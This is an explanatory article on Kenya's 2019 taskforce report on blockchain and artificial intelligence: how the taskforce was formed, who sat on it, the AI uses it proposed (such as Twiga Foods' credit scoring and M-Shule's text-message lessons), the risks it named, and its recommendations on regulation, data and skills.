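# Kenya's 2019 taskforce report on blockchain and artificial intelligence: what it said and recommended about AI

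## How the taskforce was set up and how its report came out, 2018–2019

*Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis* is a 123-page report on artificial intelligence (AI) and distributed ledgers, the record-keeping technology better known as blockchain. A taskforce wrote it under Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi academic and former permanent secretary (the top civil servant) at Kenya's ministry of information and communication technology (ICT). The taskforce gave the report to the ministry on 25 July 2019.

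The report is an early attempt by an African government to set out what AI could do for its country. Years later, The Standard's *Come up with concrete measures to harness emerging technologies* placed Kenya among the few African countries with policy documents in this field, citing the 2019 report as an example. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya*, in its online catalogue of AI policies. In *Old Cracks, New Tech*, a study for the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance, Nyabola (2021) noted that the taskforce drew examples from Mauritius, South Africa and Tunisia. She read the report's underlying argument as a warning that Kenya would lose its position if it moved too slowly.

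### Two technologies, one taskforce

In Kenya in 2019, AI mostly meant machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify. The chatbots that many people now think of first came more than three years later. John Walubengo, a computing lecturer who sat on the taskforce, explained AI twice for newspaper readers. In Nation's *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence* (2018), he called it any system that acts like humans, from chess programs to the map application that finds the nearest petrol station. A year later, in Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*, he described it as giving machines experience, in the form of data, so that they can spot patterns and then predict or act. The later description is the better guide to the report. Nyabola complained that the government's policy failed to make clear what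 counted as AI, which made the social risks hard to judge.

A distributed ledger, or blockchain, is a record that several parties keep jointly so that no single one can quietly change it. Walubengo argued in Nation that when the land registry is kept in an ordinary government database, what goes into or out of it ultimately depends on the ethics of the ministry's ICT director, and a junior technician can commit fraud without the director knowing. On a distributed ledger, computers controlled by separate bodies must agree before an entry is added, and nobody can rewrite it afterwards.

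The ministry gave both technologies to one body partly because it wanted advice on several new technologies at once. The official notice, quoted by Baraka FM, covered ledgers, AI, 5G wireless and the internet of things (everyday objects and sensors with a network connection) under the heading of disruptive technologies. Walubengo also had a technical reason for considering blockchain and AI together. He wrote in Nation that an AI system might compare a patient's chest X-ray with thousands of earlier ones and catch a disease that an expert had missed, but that faulty data would produce faulty and possibly fatal readings. He therefore wanted critical datasets on a blockchain.

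That argument is only partly right, because a blockchain protects data from tampering only after someone has entered it. An X-ray that a clinic mislabelled stays mislabelled, and a collection of images from European hospitals remains a poor sample of Kenyan patients.

### The mandate

The ICT minister, Joe Mucheru, confirmed the plan for a taskforce in January 2018, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to set up blockchain taskforce*, and people who wanted to take part had already applied to the ministry. The ministry was setting out to promote blockchain even though, the same article reported, the central bank and the capital markets regulator had warned the public to be wary of it and of cryptocurrencies. President Uhuru Kenyatta called for the taskforce in late February. By CIO Africa's account, he wanted Kenya to understand the opportunities of blockchain, the risks of cybersecurity and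 the skills that young people would need. Mucheru named the members a day later, as Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce* reported.

The taskforce's legal basis was Gazette Notice 2095, which Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* dates to 28 February 2018. The notice appeared in the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal, on 9 March. A news story of 28 February that Abacus reposted gives the fullest account of the task. The taskforce was to publish a fifteen-year roadmap for distributed ledgers and AI, beginning with recommendations for the next five years and adding further milestones in 2027 and 2032. Mucheru explained the five-year steps by saying that a year in ICT is worth almost five in the real world.

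The roadmap had to show how the two technologies could serve six areas:

- financial inclusion
- cybersecurity
- land titling
- elections
- a single digital identity
- public services in general

The stated primary objective was to make Kenya a leader in job creation through the Big Four Agenda, Kenyatta's priorities for 2017–2022: food security, affordable housing, manufacturing and universal health coverage. This objective is relevant because the taskforce later saw automation as one of the dangers of AI.

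Accounts of the deadline differ. Abacus carried a story saying the taskforce had three months to make its recommendations. Baraka FM, working from the gazette notice, wrote that a progress report was due after three months. If Baraka FM was right, the taskforce had more time than most of the press assumed.

### The members

CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* published biographies of nine of the eleven people whom Mucheru named in 2018. Besides Ndemo, whom the article credits with a part in earning Kenya the name "Silicon Savannah", they were:

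| Member | Position in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Juliana Rotich | Co-founder of Ushahidi, a Kenyan maker of crowdsourcing software; partner in a venture fund |
| Stephen Chege | Director of corporate affairs at Safaricom, the country's largest mobile operator |
| Charity Wayua | Head of the public-sector team at IBM Research Africa |
| Elizabeth Ondula | Software engineer at IBM Research Africa |
| John Walubengo | Dean of computing at Multimedia University of Kenya |
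| Fred Michuki | Managing director of Mobile Financial Solutions, formerly of Standard Chartered bank |
| Lesley Mbogo | Head of mobile apps at M-KOPA Solar |
| Michael Onyango | Project lead at AfricaCreativeHub; former ICT minister of Kisumu county |

The other two were John Gitau and Mahmoud Mohamed Noor.

The members were technologists and business people, several of whom already worked with the government. Wayua's team, for instance, was advising it on reforms to the business environment. Machine learning appears once in the nine biographies, among the other skills of Ondula, who worked mainly on blockchain. Chege's job at Safaricom included relations with regulators and, in CIO Africa's words, safeguarding the company's interests. Safaricom runs M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that handles much of Kenya's retail payment traffic, and the taskforce later recommended a national payment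 gateway and a digital currency. Safaricom clearly had a stake in the result, though this doesn't show that anyone steered the text.

Published counts of the membership range from ten to fourteen because some leave out the chairman and the list later grew. The figure of ten in the 2018 story excludes the chairman, and the eleven in other reports includes him. In July 2019 Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, listed thirteen people besides Ndemo, which makes the fourteen given in press coverage of the release. Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi are new on that list, and Lesley Chege, presumably the same person as Lesley Mbogo, appears in her place. South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain* mentions two employers missing from the 2018 biographies, Cisco and the African Development Bank.

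### A sceptical public and a late report

The taskforce started work a few months after the disputed 2017 election, which had relied heavily on technology. Nyabola calls that election deeply flawed. The mobile networks it needed were unavailable, there was no alternative, and the official in charge of running the process had been assassinated. By her account, many Kenyans met the announcement of a taskforce on AI and blockchain with disbelief, because the administration had not shown that it could use technology to deliver political results, or that it wanted to. Fears of an economic crisis added to the doubts. Elections were nevertheless one of the six areas in the taskforce's mandate.

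The taskforce invited outside memoranda and presentations, with a deadline of 13 April 2018, according to BitcoinKE's *Kenya Blockchain Taskforce Memoranda / Presentations close on 13th April 2018* (2018). Onyango later said that the taskforce received about 150 presentations and that about 90 people came to see it, some of them from abroad.

He gave those figures in a university talk in November 2018, which Kondo (2018) covered for a national newspaper in *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*. Onyango said the report was finished and the taskforce had asked Mucheru for an appointment to hand it over. The report was then 192 pages long, but the version that came out eight months later had 123. Nobody seems to have publicly explained the difference, which may as easily come from layout or appendices as from cuts.

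On 1 April 2019 Ali Hussein, a consultant, asked on the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan network for people interested in ICT policy, whether the report should already have come out. He addressed the question to Ndemo by name (Hussein, 2019, *Blockchain Taskforce Report*), but Ndemo did not answer in the thread. Another subscriber listed the report among six policy documents waiting for the government to act, including the data protection bill. After subscribers learned that the ministry had just met KEPSA, a business association, the discussion turned to who gets consulted. Hussein warned against confusing KEPSA with the Kenyan people.

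### The handover

Mucheru received the report on 25 July 2019, almost seventeen months after he had named the taskforce. According to Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war*, he told the audience that he had been sued for not releasing it and could now comfortably forward it to the president. Korir recorded for the ministry that Mucheru promised Kenyans would be able to give their views, the report would then go to parliament for discussion, and the government would fully support the recommendations. The ministry put the text online at once in a file named "blockchain".

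The promise of full support seemed at odds with the promise to consult first. Mucheru was slightly more careful in remarks that Techweez (2019) quoted the next day. He said the recommendations had "come from the industry" and that the government would "definitely examine and support them". Techweez took this to mean that the government would scrutinise them further before making any decision.

The speeches were mostly about corruption and elections, and hardly mentioned AI except in the phrase "blockchain and AI". Nation reported that Mucheru looked forward to an electronic vote in 2022 with a winner by midnight, and argued that people who trust M-Pesa should also trust technology to deliver a fair election. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because M-Pesa customers can check their balance after every payment, but a secret ballot gives voters no similar way to check their vote.

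### The contents

Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya’s Blockchain adoption* counted twelve recommendations in the report, alongside a policy and regulatory framework that also took in big data, 5G and the internet of things. BitcoinKE, a Kenyan site for cryptocurrency news, itemised twelve as well:

| Aim | Means |
|---|---|
| End corruption | Transparent blockchain records that nobody can alter |
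| Reduce the national debt | A framework for digital assets |
| Strengthen elections | Polling results in real time, on an unalterable record |
| Widen access to finance and cut transaction costs | A national payment gateway using blockchain |
| Improve public services | A "single source of truth" for government, on blockchain |
| Create a sovereign digital currency | A currency like M-Pesa that people can also trade abroad |
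| Deliver affordable housing | Transparent matching of buyers and sellers on blockchain |
| Make health care and medicines safer | Tracking of medical supplies and services |
| Expand manufacturing and stop counterfeits | A clear view of goods along the whole production chain |
| Improve cybersecurity | A decentralised version of the internet's address system |
| Secure land titles | Digital land records and tokens on blockchain |
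| Ease cross-border trade | Blockchain records to cut shipping delays and tax losses |

None of the twelve recommendations, as BitcoinKE worded them, mentions AI. BitcoinKE is a cryptocurrency site, which may well have skewed its summary, and its list is incomplete. It leaves out food security, one of the Big Four, though Business Daily described recommendations on food security that included using AI to detect fraud. But Nyabola, who had no leaning towards cryptocurrency, came to a similar view. She found the report less specific about AI than about ledgers, and concluded that the government saw ledgers as far more useful for improving how Kenya is run.

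The taskforce's concern with corruption explains much of the imbalance. It named corruption as the major obstacle to nation-building, and Mucheru repeated the point almost word for word in ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption* (2019). In a passage that Business Daily quoted, the taskforce proposed using blockchain and AI together as the remedy, "given that they offer transparency and immutability". A ledger has those properties, but a machine-learning model does not, because its workings are often hard to inspect and its owner can retrain it at any time. The taskforce cited Spain, Ghana, Georgia and Ukraine as users of both technologies against corruption, but Business Today's *How blockchain technology can help reduce fraud in Kenya* described the projects in the last three as land registries on a blockchain.

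The taskforce's own discussion of AI takes up a small part of the report. Nyabola cites pages between 39 and 46 for its Kenyan examples, its suggestions under the Big Four and its warning about the lack of local data. The proposals for regulation and for a standing group of experts appear from page 79.

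## What the report said AI could do for Kenya

The taskforce said AI could analyse data, make decisions more efficient and predict events. Nyabola, whose paper gives the fullest account of this part of the report, found that all three claims rested on the premise that AI could improve government decisions if it had enough of the right information. In practice the benefits overlap. A health ministry that wanted to keep clinics supplied with malaria drugs, for example, would analyse past orders, predict next month's shortages and decide sooner where to send stock. Only the prediction calls for machine learning, and even there an average of past orders might work nearly as well.

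This is why Nyabola's complaint about the missing definition of AI matters. Kenyan banks and insurers had used narrow AI models for years, meaning software that a developer has trained for a single task. All the uses that the taskforce proposed were narrow too. But several of its proposals could call for a trained model, a set of fixed rules or just a better database, and without a definition of AI, a reader can't tell which.

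The table lists the main uses. The first column is based on accounts by Nyabola and Business Daily, and the rest describes how such systems usually work.

| Use | Data that goes in | What the system produces | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting drought and pests | Weather records, past droughts and outbreaks | The chance of either in a given area | Farmers, county officials |
| Detecting food fraud | Supplier records, laboratory tests | A list of suspicious consignments | Food inspectors |
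| Triage | Symptoms, temperature, blood pressure | A ranking of patients by urgency | Nurses |
| Diagnosis | Scans, slides, patient histories | The likeliest disease | Doctors |
| Detecting payment fraud | Transactions, confirmed cases of fraud | Payments that resemble past fraud | Banks |
| Checking banks' reports | Figures that banks send the central bank | Figures that look out of line | Bank supervisors |
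| Maintaining machines | Sensor readings, past breakdowns | Machines likely to fail soon | Factory engineers |
| Valuing property | Past sales, location, size | An estimated price | Buyers, lenders |

### Food and farming

The taskforce suggested that AI could analyse large sets of weather data to predict changes in the climate, and use those changes to predict droughts and pest attacks. As an example of Kenyan research on drought forecasting, Nyabola cites work published in 2011 by Masinde and Bagula, who tried to combine modern forecasting with the methods African communities already used to predict drought.

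However, a drought model has few examples to learn from. Kenya has two main rainy seasons a year, so thirty years of good records cover about sixty seasons, and only some of those were dry. Pest outbreaks are harder still to predict, because that takes records of where and when earlier outbreaks happened as well as weather data.

On food safety, Business Daily reported that the taskforce wanted AI and analytics to detect fraud, trace unsafe products and train farmers to improve quality. AI could plausibly help detect fraud by choosing which consignments an inspector should test. Tracing depends mainly on record-keeping. If everyone who handles a batch of milk logs it, an official can follow it back to the farm with an ordinary database search, but AI can't recover the trail without those records. The taskforce also proposed a service that would let citizens check where food came from and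 a blockchain token for paying out farm subsidies, neither of which needs AI.

### Health

The report said AI could make health care more affordable by speeding up triage (sorting patients by urgency) and bringing specialists closer to patients. A specialist in Nairobi can already advise a rural clinic by video call. AI adds to this when it takes over part of the specialist's work.

In 2019, the University of Helsinki and the Kinondo Health Centre began a project of that kind in Kenya, using software to examine images of Pap smears, samples of cells from the cervix, and pick out abnormal cells before cancer developed. Pathologists and their equipment are scarce in Kenya, so the potential saving is large. In an early paper that Nyabola quotes, Holmström and colleagues concluded that the method "can achieve a diagnostic accuracy close to the level of highly trained experts". The paper came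 out in 2020, so the taskforce could not have relied on it. The taskforce did cite medical studies that had collected data from Kenyans, according to Nyabola, who does not name them.

Nyabola is more doubtful about using AI to predict which people are at risk. Balzer and colleagues studied rural Kenya and Uganda and found that machine learning was better at identifying people likely to acquire HIV, so that health workers could offer them prevention first. Nyabola objected that the risk changes over time. Having an infected spouse is always a risk, but young women are at high risk only in the present epidemic, and other groups were more exposed in the past. This is a good reason to keep retraining such a model on new cases, but a weaker reason to do without one, since health workers' rules of thumb also go out of date.

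Business Daily listed fewer misdiagnoses among the report's aims, but most of the health recommendations the newspaper described were about protecting records from tampering, managing patients' consent and tracing medicines. A ledger or a well-run database could do all of that without AI. The taskforce also wanted to reward patients who made their data available for medical research. This would have helped AI indirectly, because diagnostic models need local data, which the taskforce knew was scarce.

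### Manufacturing and housing

The taskforce expected automation in factories to raise quality by predicting machine failures and reducing waste. Nyabola, citing the market research firm Technavio, noted that the main uses of AI worldwide were industrial, such as predictive maintenance and quality control. Factory automation was therefore one of the taskforce's safer suggestions, although neither of its two Kenyan examples came from a factory.

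For housing, the taskforce proposed better search tools for landlords, renters and buyers, and help with valuing land and property. According to Business Daily, it also asked the government to computerise land records nationwide. Valuation models are trained on recorded sales, so until that happened they would have had little data from outside the formal market.

### Finance

The taskforce wanted Kenya to use blockchain and AI to identify signs of fraud, and it wanted a law requiring financial institutions to report fraud. Those reports would help train the AI, because a fraud model learns by comparing honest payments with confirmed cases of fraud. Without such a law, banks worried about their reputation have reason to keep those cases quiet.

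The report also recommended that the central bank use blockchain and AI to verify what institutions report to it. Software could flag a bank whose bad loans stayed unusually low while those of similar banks rose, and a supervisor could then ask for the loan files. The software couldn't determine the true figure without access to the bank's own records.

Kenya already had a large market for lending to people without a credit record. M-Shwari, for instance, offers small loans through M-Pesa. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises 2019 research on M-Shwari by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that 34% of eligible borrowers took up the loans. They also found that the loans made people about six percentage points less likely to go without essential spending when their incomes fell. This is good evidence that small phone loans help, but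 it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on machine learning.

### Twiga Foods

The taskforce's example of AI in lending was Twiga Foods, which Peter Njonjo and Grant Brooke founded in 2014 to connect farmers with small shops and kiosks. According to Nyabola, the report said Twiga combined AI with blockchain to track goods and produce verifiable credit information, so that it could extend credit to small traders who would otherwise be ineligible.

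The lending system came from a pilot with IBM Research Africa, the employer of two taskforce members, Wayua and Ondula. IBM announced the results in April 2018, but WeeTracker's *Kenya’s Twiga Foods Cultivates Blockchain Microfinancing Partnership With IBM* dates the test itself to 2017. It worked like this:

1. A kiosk owner's orders from Twiga left a record of purchases on a mobile device.
2. A machine-learning model used that record to predict how likely the owner was to repay a loan, and turned the prediction into a credit score.
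3. When the owner placed a new order, a text message offered a choice of loans.
4. The owner replied, and the loan paid for the order.
5. The owner repaid after four or eight days, and IBM used the repayment record to improve later offers.

An order history is a sensible basis for a score, because someone who buys tomatoes and onions every few days, in steady or growing amounts, probably has regular customers. The design also limited the risk, because traders could use the money only for stock, as Nairobi Business Monthly explained.

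After the score was calculated, the blockchain managed the loan from application to repayment through smart contracts, programs that carry out each step once the agreed conditions are met. Solomon Assefa, a vice president at IBM Research, said in BloombergQuint's *Blockchain Is Opening Up Kenya’s $20 Billion Informal Economy* that an unchangeable history of transactions would let banks reach more customers and shopkeepers get credit. This could be useful if many banks and suppliers shared the history, but in the pilot all the orders went to one supplier, so an ordinary database could have held them just as well.

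Unlock Blockchain, a trade news site, carried the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the pilot | Eight weeks |
| Kiosks taking part | 220 |
| Loans | More than 220 |
| Average loan | 3,020 shillings (about $30) |
| Interest | 1% for four days, 2% for eight |
| Change in order size | Up 30% |
| Change in retailers' profits | Up 6% on average |

Interest on the average loan was about 30 shillings for four days or 60 for eight. That is cheap for a trader who can sell the stock within the week, but the same daily rate comes to about 91% over a year, without compounding.

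The pilot was also very small. The loans totaled roughly $6,600, with only about one for each kiosk, so the model had hardly any repayment history to learn from. Twiga supplied 2,600 kiosks at the time, according to the business news site Bizcommunity, so about one in twelve took part. The companies' order and profit figures suggest that credit helped traders. AI's role was to predict who would repay, and those figures don't measure how well it did that.

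IBM planned to offer the platform to more small businesses across Africa by the end of 2018, according to CIO Africa's *How IBM scientists are using machine learning and blockchain to help distribute*. Three years later, Nyabola described Twiga's use of AI as at an early stage, with little public information about it.

Twiga raised about $185 million in equity and debt. Wakoba (2026), in *Twiga Foods Enters Administration After Raising $185 Million*, traces its decline to 2023, when the company dismissed about 283 people, a third of its staff, and faced a possible liquidation petition over an unpaid cloud computing bill. It settled that dispute in January 2024. In 2025 it moved towards distributing consumer goods in general and temporarily suspended its own deliveries in Nairobi. Its operating company entered administration on 17 August 2026 at its board's request, according to Techweez's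 *Twiga Foods Placed Under Administration Over Financial Troubles* (2026). The parent company followed in September, according to Bwire (2026), in *Tanzania’s East Africa Foods Raises $40M to Expand into Kenya*.

Administration is a rescue procedure, and the administrator may still restructure or sell the business. But Techweez noted that no Kenyan start-up had come through administration and kept operating. Business Daily's *Investors lose Sh93bn in Kenya startup failures* counted Twiga among 13 ventures that had collapsed in five years.

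The failure is weak evidence about how well credit scoring works. Wakoba blames much of it on the cost of warehouses, vehicles, staff and stock, which a better model would not have removed. The idea behind the pilot has since spread. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, describes Kenya as Africa's leader in digital lending. Lenders there have responded to defaults by relying more on algorithmic scores and looking for new sources of data on customers' behaviour.

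### M-Shule

The other Kenyan example was M-Shule, Swahili for "mobile school", which teaches primary pupils by text message. At the handover, Ndemo told ITWeb Africa that AI could improve learning by supporting "personalised virtual lessons".

M-Shule sends a pupil a short lesson from the national curriculum, then uses the pupil's answers to gauge what they have understood and choose the next lesson. A child who keeps getting fractions wrong, for example, might get an easier question. Parents and schools receive reports on the child's progress. The basic subscription for parents cost $1 a month per child, according to WeeTracker's *Mshule Won’t Let Poor Internet Get In The Way*.

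Using text messages was probably the best part of the design, because many more families have a basic phone than a tablet. EdTech Hub's *A new research study on equity and SMS-based personalised learning in Kenya* (2022) pointed out that adaptive apps on tablets had narrowed the gap between girls and boys in Malawi, but that needing a tablet is itself a barrier. It is less clear how much AI the service required, since either a trained model or a fixed rule, such as moving a pupil up after three right answers, can choose the next question.

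M-Shule's pilot seems to have ended before 2018, the year Nyabola gives for it. Engineers Without Borders Canada's *M-Shule* describes a six-month trial in 2017 with 400 pupils at 15 schools in Nairobi, who spent an hour a week on maths and English. Their exam scores rose by 23%, and the full service opened in January 2018.

That rise in scores means little unless similar pupils without M-Shule did worse, because scores also change with ordinary teaching and the difficulty of the exam. The source of the figure also had an interest. M-Shule's founder, Claire Mongeau, told How we made it in Africa's *Startup snapshot* that the investment arm of Engineers Without Borders Canada had funded the pilot. In 2022, EdTech Hub announced its own study, which it called the first peer-reviewed research on how this technology affects learning in poorer countries, so the taskforce had no such research to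 go on in 2019.

The pandemic then closed Kenya's schools and delayed M-Shule's expansion, and the company switched to sending pupils health and safety information. A review of the national curriculum slowed the expansion further. Nyabola concluded that even the most advanced technology will flounder without sound policy in its own sector. Researchers were still studying M-Shule in 2022, but it is uncertain whether it was operating in late 2026.

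### Public services

The taskforce based its case for fighting corruption with technology on the properties of ledgers, but AI could also help. Software could compare a ministry's payments with thousands of earlier ones and flag a supplier who charged three times the usual price for cement, or a group of bidders who seemed to take turns winning. An auditor would still need to open an investigation and have the independence to finish it.

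The report's promise of faster decisions was vaguer. Nyabola warned against taking efficiency for granted, because large state projects in Kenya, including the planned technology city at Konza, had often become heavy burdens on the budget with no clear timetable or measure of success. Most of the report's foreign examples came from Europe, Asia and North America, where governments generally have more complete digital records.

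Officials also had more plans for blockchain than for AI. CIO Africa's *Is achieving Kenya’s ‘Big 4’ agenda a job for emerging technologies?* covered a speech that Jerome Ochieng, the ICT ministry's principal secretary, gave at an AI conference in Nairobi before the report came out. He praised M-Shule for its use of AI, but the government plans he described, for allocating 500,000 affordable homes, reporting election results and registering land, all relied on blockchain.

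Nyabola took the choice of two start-ups as a sign that Kenya's private sector was ahead of the state in using AI. She also saw that the choice suited the taskforce, because local examples supported the argument that Kenya was nearly ready for AI and needed only a helpful policy. Trials with 220 kiosks and 400 pupils are weak evidence for that argument. They showed that Kenyan developers could build such systems, but both were private services, and neither tested whether a ministry could run one.

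The difference mattered to her because she thought the government wanted to move AI from industrial uses to public-facing ones, which raise different ethical questions. AI can improve a process in industry or farming without affecting anyone's rights, but in policing, the media or surveillance it affects life, free expression and free movement. She argued that a human must be able to intervene in those uses.

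Her distinction is useful but doesn't always match how much harm a system can do. She counted Twiga among the industry-facing uses, yet a trader who gets a bad score from its model may lose a loan and never learn why. M-Shule was her main example of a public-facing use. She rightly worried about children's privacy, but a mistake by its model gives a pupil one badly chosen lesson. The harm a wrong decision does to someone, and whether that person can challenge it, are probably better guides to how much human oversight a system needs.

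## The risks the report named and the measures it recommended

Nyabola found four dangers of AI in the report:

- mass unemployment, especially in the civil service, as software takes over tasks
- loss of privacy, as the state gains new ways to watch people and collect data about them
- unethical systems of the kind other countries had already seen, which pick up bias or learn from bad data
- AI as a weapon, in cyberattacks but also in physical attacks, for example with drones

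Akello's (2022) policy brief for the digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative, *Artificial Intelligence in Kenya*, gives a shorter list of risks from page 42 of the report: loss of privacy, weaponisation and redundancy. Akello says the taskforce attributed all three to a lack of regulation. This explanation is plausible for loss of privacy but less so for redundancy, because a law on AI would not normally stop a ministry from replacing its clerks.

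Government offices are an obvious target for automation because so much of their work is copying, checking and filing forms. The shared records that the taskforce wanted could eliminate much of that work without any AI. For example, if every ministry could read a birth record that one clerk had entered, nobody would need to type it again. Akello cites a World Economic Forum estimate that 52% of jobs in Kenya are susceptible to automation. Such estimates describe what machines could technically do, but employers have less reason to automate where wages are low.

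Surveillance in Nairobi already posed a danger to privacy. Akello describes Huawei's Safe City project, which connected 1,800 high-definition cameras across the city and set up a police command centre serving 195 stations. Facial recognition can search all the footage for one person, whereas officers can watch only a few screens at a time.

Nyabola and Akello seem to differ on what the taskforce meant by weaponisation. Nyabola mentions cybersecurity and drones, while Akello explains it as the violation of human rights. Most of Akello's examples are of political propaganda, including messages in the 2017 election campaign that targeted voters by ethnicity, religion, gender and age. These dangers need different remedies, because punishing people who break into government servers does not stop a campaign that buys its voter data openly.

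### Systems trained on foreign data

According to Nyabola, the taskforce warned on page 43 that local data for training AI was scarce. Many existing systems had been trained on data about countries unlike Kenya, so they were at high risk of working badly or doing harm.

A machine learning model may fail on data that differs from its training data. For example, developers might train a crop-disease model on photographs from large American farms, where maize fields contain only maize. On Kenyan smallholdings, beans often grow between the maize rows, and the model may mistake a healthy bean leaf for diseased maize. The developers could still report 95% accuracy in good faith if they tested the model on more photographs from the same American farms. They would have to test it on Kenyan photographs to find the fault.

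Kenya had seen a similar problem on social media. Akello cites a working group, including the free-speech organisation Article 19, that found the platforms' global moderation standards did not match how hate speech and disinformation appear in Kenya. Much of the hateful material from the 2017 election stayed online even after people reported it. Better training data alone wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the platforms' written standards were part of it.

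Data can be scarce because nobody has recorded it, because it exists only on paper, or because a company such as Safaricom holds it. Kenya came 78th of 94 countries in the Global Open Data Index for 2016/17, which Akello also cites, but that index measures how much data governments publish rather than how much exists. Surveys would solve the problem of unrecorded data, scanning that of paper records, and data-sharing rules that of data held by companies. The taskforce's proposals did more about paper records than about the other two problems.

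### Networks, records and identity

The taskforce addressed most of its recommendations to the government as a whole. The Standard reported that there was no concrete roadmap for carrying them out and that the taskforce had pointed to a lack of capacity and policy for some of them.

The taskforce wanted the government to extend the domestic fibre-optic network. This would indirectly help people use AI. For example, a rural clinic needs a fast connection to send scans to a remote server for analysis. But cables don't make the internet affordable, and Akello lists the cost of access and devices, along with weak digital skills, among the reasons many Kenyans were offline.

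Business Daily reported that, as part of the plan to computerise land records, the taskforce wanted the government to review and amend the Land Registration Act and the Community Land Act, and to write guidelines for electronic titles. Scanned deeds would not be useful for AI until a person or a program extracted each plot's size, location and sale price from the images.

The taskforce also recommended going ahead with Huduma Namba, the single identity number planned under the National Integrated Identity Management System (NIIMS). Nyabola describes the identity database as the report's "single source of truth". Business Daily instead applies that phrase to a blockchain for all government documents and services, with Huduma Namba identifying the person using it. Ndemo's remarks are closer to Business Daily's account. He said at a 2019 conference that NIIMS would be a starting point for government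 services based on blockchain, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya launches digital economy blueprint*. South Africa Today reported that each citizen would also get a "digital locker" for papers such as birth certificates and credit reports.

A single identity number matters for AI because it lets officials join records that different offices hold. A health ministry could link hospital visits to household income to find out which families skip treatment because of cost. The police could use the same number to follow a person across databases. An error in the central record would reach every office that relied on it. Nyabola adds that Kenya's existing identity system discriminated against minorities. People without papers would be missing from the new data, so any model trained on it would contain little information about them.

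The taskforce endorsed a registration drive that was already under way. The government had announced it in February 2019, five months before receiving the report, and planned to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints, from every resident over the age of six.

### Skills, research and funding

The taskforce thought that AI and distributed ledgers would succeed only if citizens understood the technologies and their implications, so it called for widespread public education. Business Daily described narrower measures, including campaigns on financial literacy and fraud, training for farmers, and help for medical professionals to improve their skills. None of this would train many people to build or audit AI systems, which takes years of study. Only about one in four Kenyan graduates had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, according to figures that Akello cites.

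The taskforce encouraged local research so that Kenya could develop its own responses to the problems AI raised (p. 46). Akello found in 2022 that the government funded no AI research projects, and that international organisations paid for most of the work through centres such as the Microsoft and IBM laboratories in Nairobi. Foreign sponsors usually choose the research questions, though they can fund excellent work on Kenyan farming or health.

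To keep its advice up to date, the taskforce proposed a "brain trust", a standing group of experts who would follow AI developments worldwide and help the ministry prepare for their effects on Kenya. TokenPost, a cryptocurrency news site, described the group's remit as all emerging technologies and their future applications. The group was a sensible addition to a fifteen-year roadmap, because nobody in 2019 could predict which systems would exist in 2032.

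The ministry backed the idea on the day of the handover, in a post that TokenPost reproduced, and said the group would "give life to this report". The group would therefore have to help put the report into practice as well as spot new technology. People who are good at spotting new technology may have no power to make the treasury or the central bank act, and neither Nyabola nor TokenPost mentions a budget or formal powers for the group.

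The taskforce wanted more investment, particularly through public–private partnerships, in which companies share the cost or the running of a project with the state. Its clearest example was the national payment gateway, which Korir explained would be a central point connecting banks, cash machines and mobile money. Partnerships suited the taskforce's commercial ideas better than its public ones, because a company can charge a fee on each payment through a gateway but would struggle to earn anything from a drought warning that every farmer can hear for free, or from checking a ministry's software for bias.

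### Rights, consent and bias

Akello found three general recommendations on AI on page 44: write policies that promote AI and protect human rights, create an "ecosystem" that supports its development, and analyse its potential risks and take steps to reduce them. The third meant that much of the work on risk was still to be done.

*Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), a survey of the field, overstates the taskforce's role when it credits it with giving the government strategic direction on a roadmap to uphold human rights. The taskforce recommended writing policies, which falls short of a roadmap. Most of the survey's summary closely follows the ministry's own account of the handover, which doesn't mention human rights.

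The proposals on consent were more concrete, at least for patients. The taskforce wanted to use technology for "consent management", which means recording who may see a patient's file and for what purpose. A woman might allow a cancer study to use her scans, and the system would block an insurer's request for the same images. She could later withdraw her consent, but if researchers had already trained a model on her scans, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them.

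The proposed rewards for patients who shared their data partly answer Nyabola's complaint that university groups had developed some of the health technologies in the report and then founded companies to profit from them, although Kenyans had supplied the data for free. Rewards would give patients a share of the gain, but they would also pressure poor patients to agree. Nyabola also doubted that people could give informed consent when nobody had fully explained the technology to them.

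Neither Nyabola nor Akello describes a rule requiring anyone to test a system for bias before using it on the public, though the proposed risk analysis might have led to one.

### Permissive rules and a cybercrime law

The taskforce wanted permissive regulation that would encourage people to develop and use AI, but stricter enforcement on cybersecurity. It asked the government to bring the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018 into operation, make sure the national coordination committee was in place, and enforce the law regularly.

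The *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), by CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes that committee's work. The committee advises the government on the security of blockchain, mobile money and critical infrastructure, coordinates the security agencies' work on cybercrime, and sets standards for the owners of critical systems. AI is not on the list, though CIPIT thinks the committee's mandate leaves room for it to advise on AI. The omission hardly matters for many attacks, since someone who uses AI to write ten thousand fraudulent emails is still committing fraud.

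### The regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under supervision while a regulator relaxes some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the aim as making testing cheaper and easier without harming consumers.

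Accounts differ on the scope of the regulatory sandboxes the taskforce proposed. Business Daily and TokenPost describe a legal and regulatory sandbox for fintech (financial technology), which Business Daily lists among the steps needed for the payment gateway. Of the three accounts, only Nyabola's extends the idea to AI in general. Citing page 79, she describes sandboxes that would suspend existing laws where these might prohibit some AI activities.

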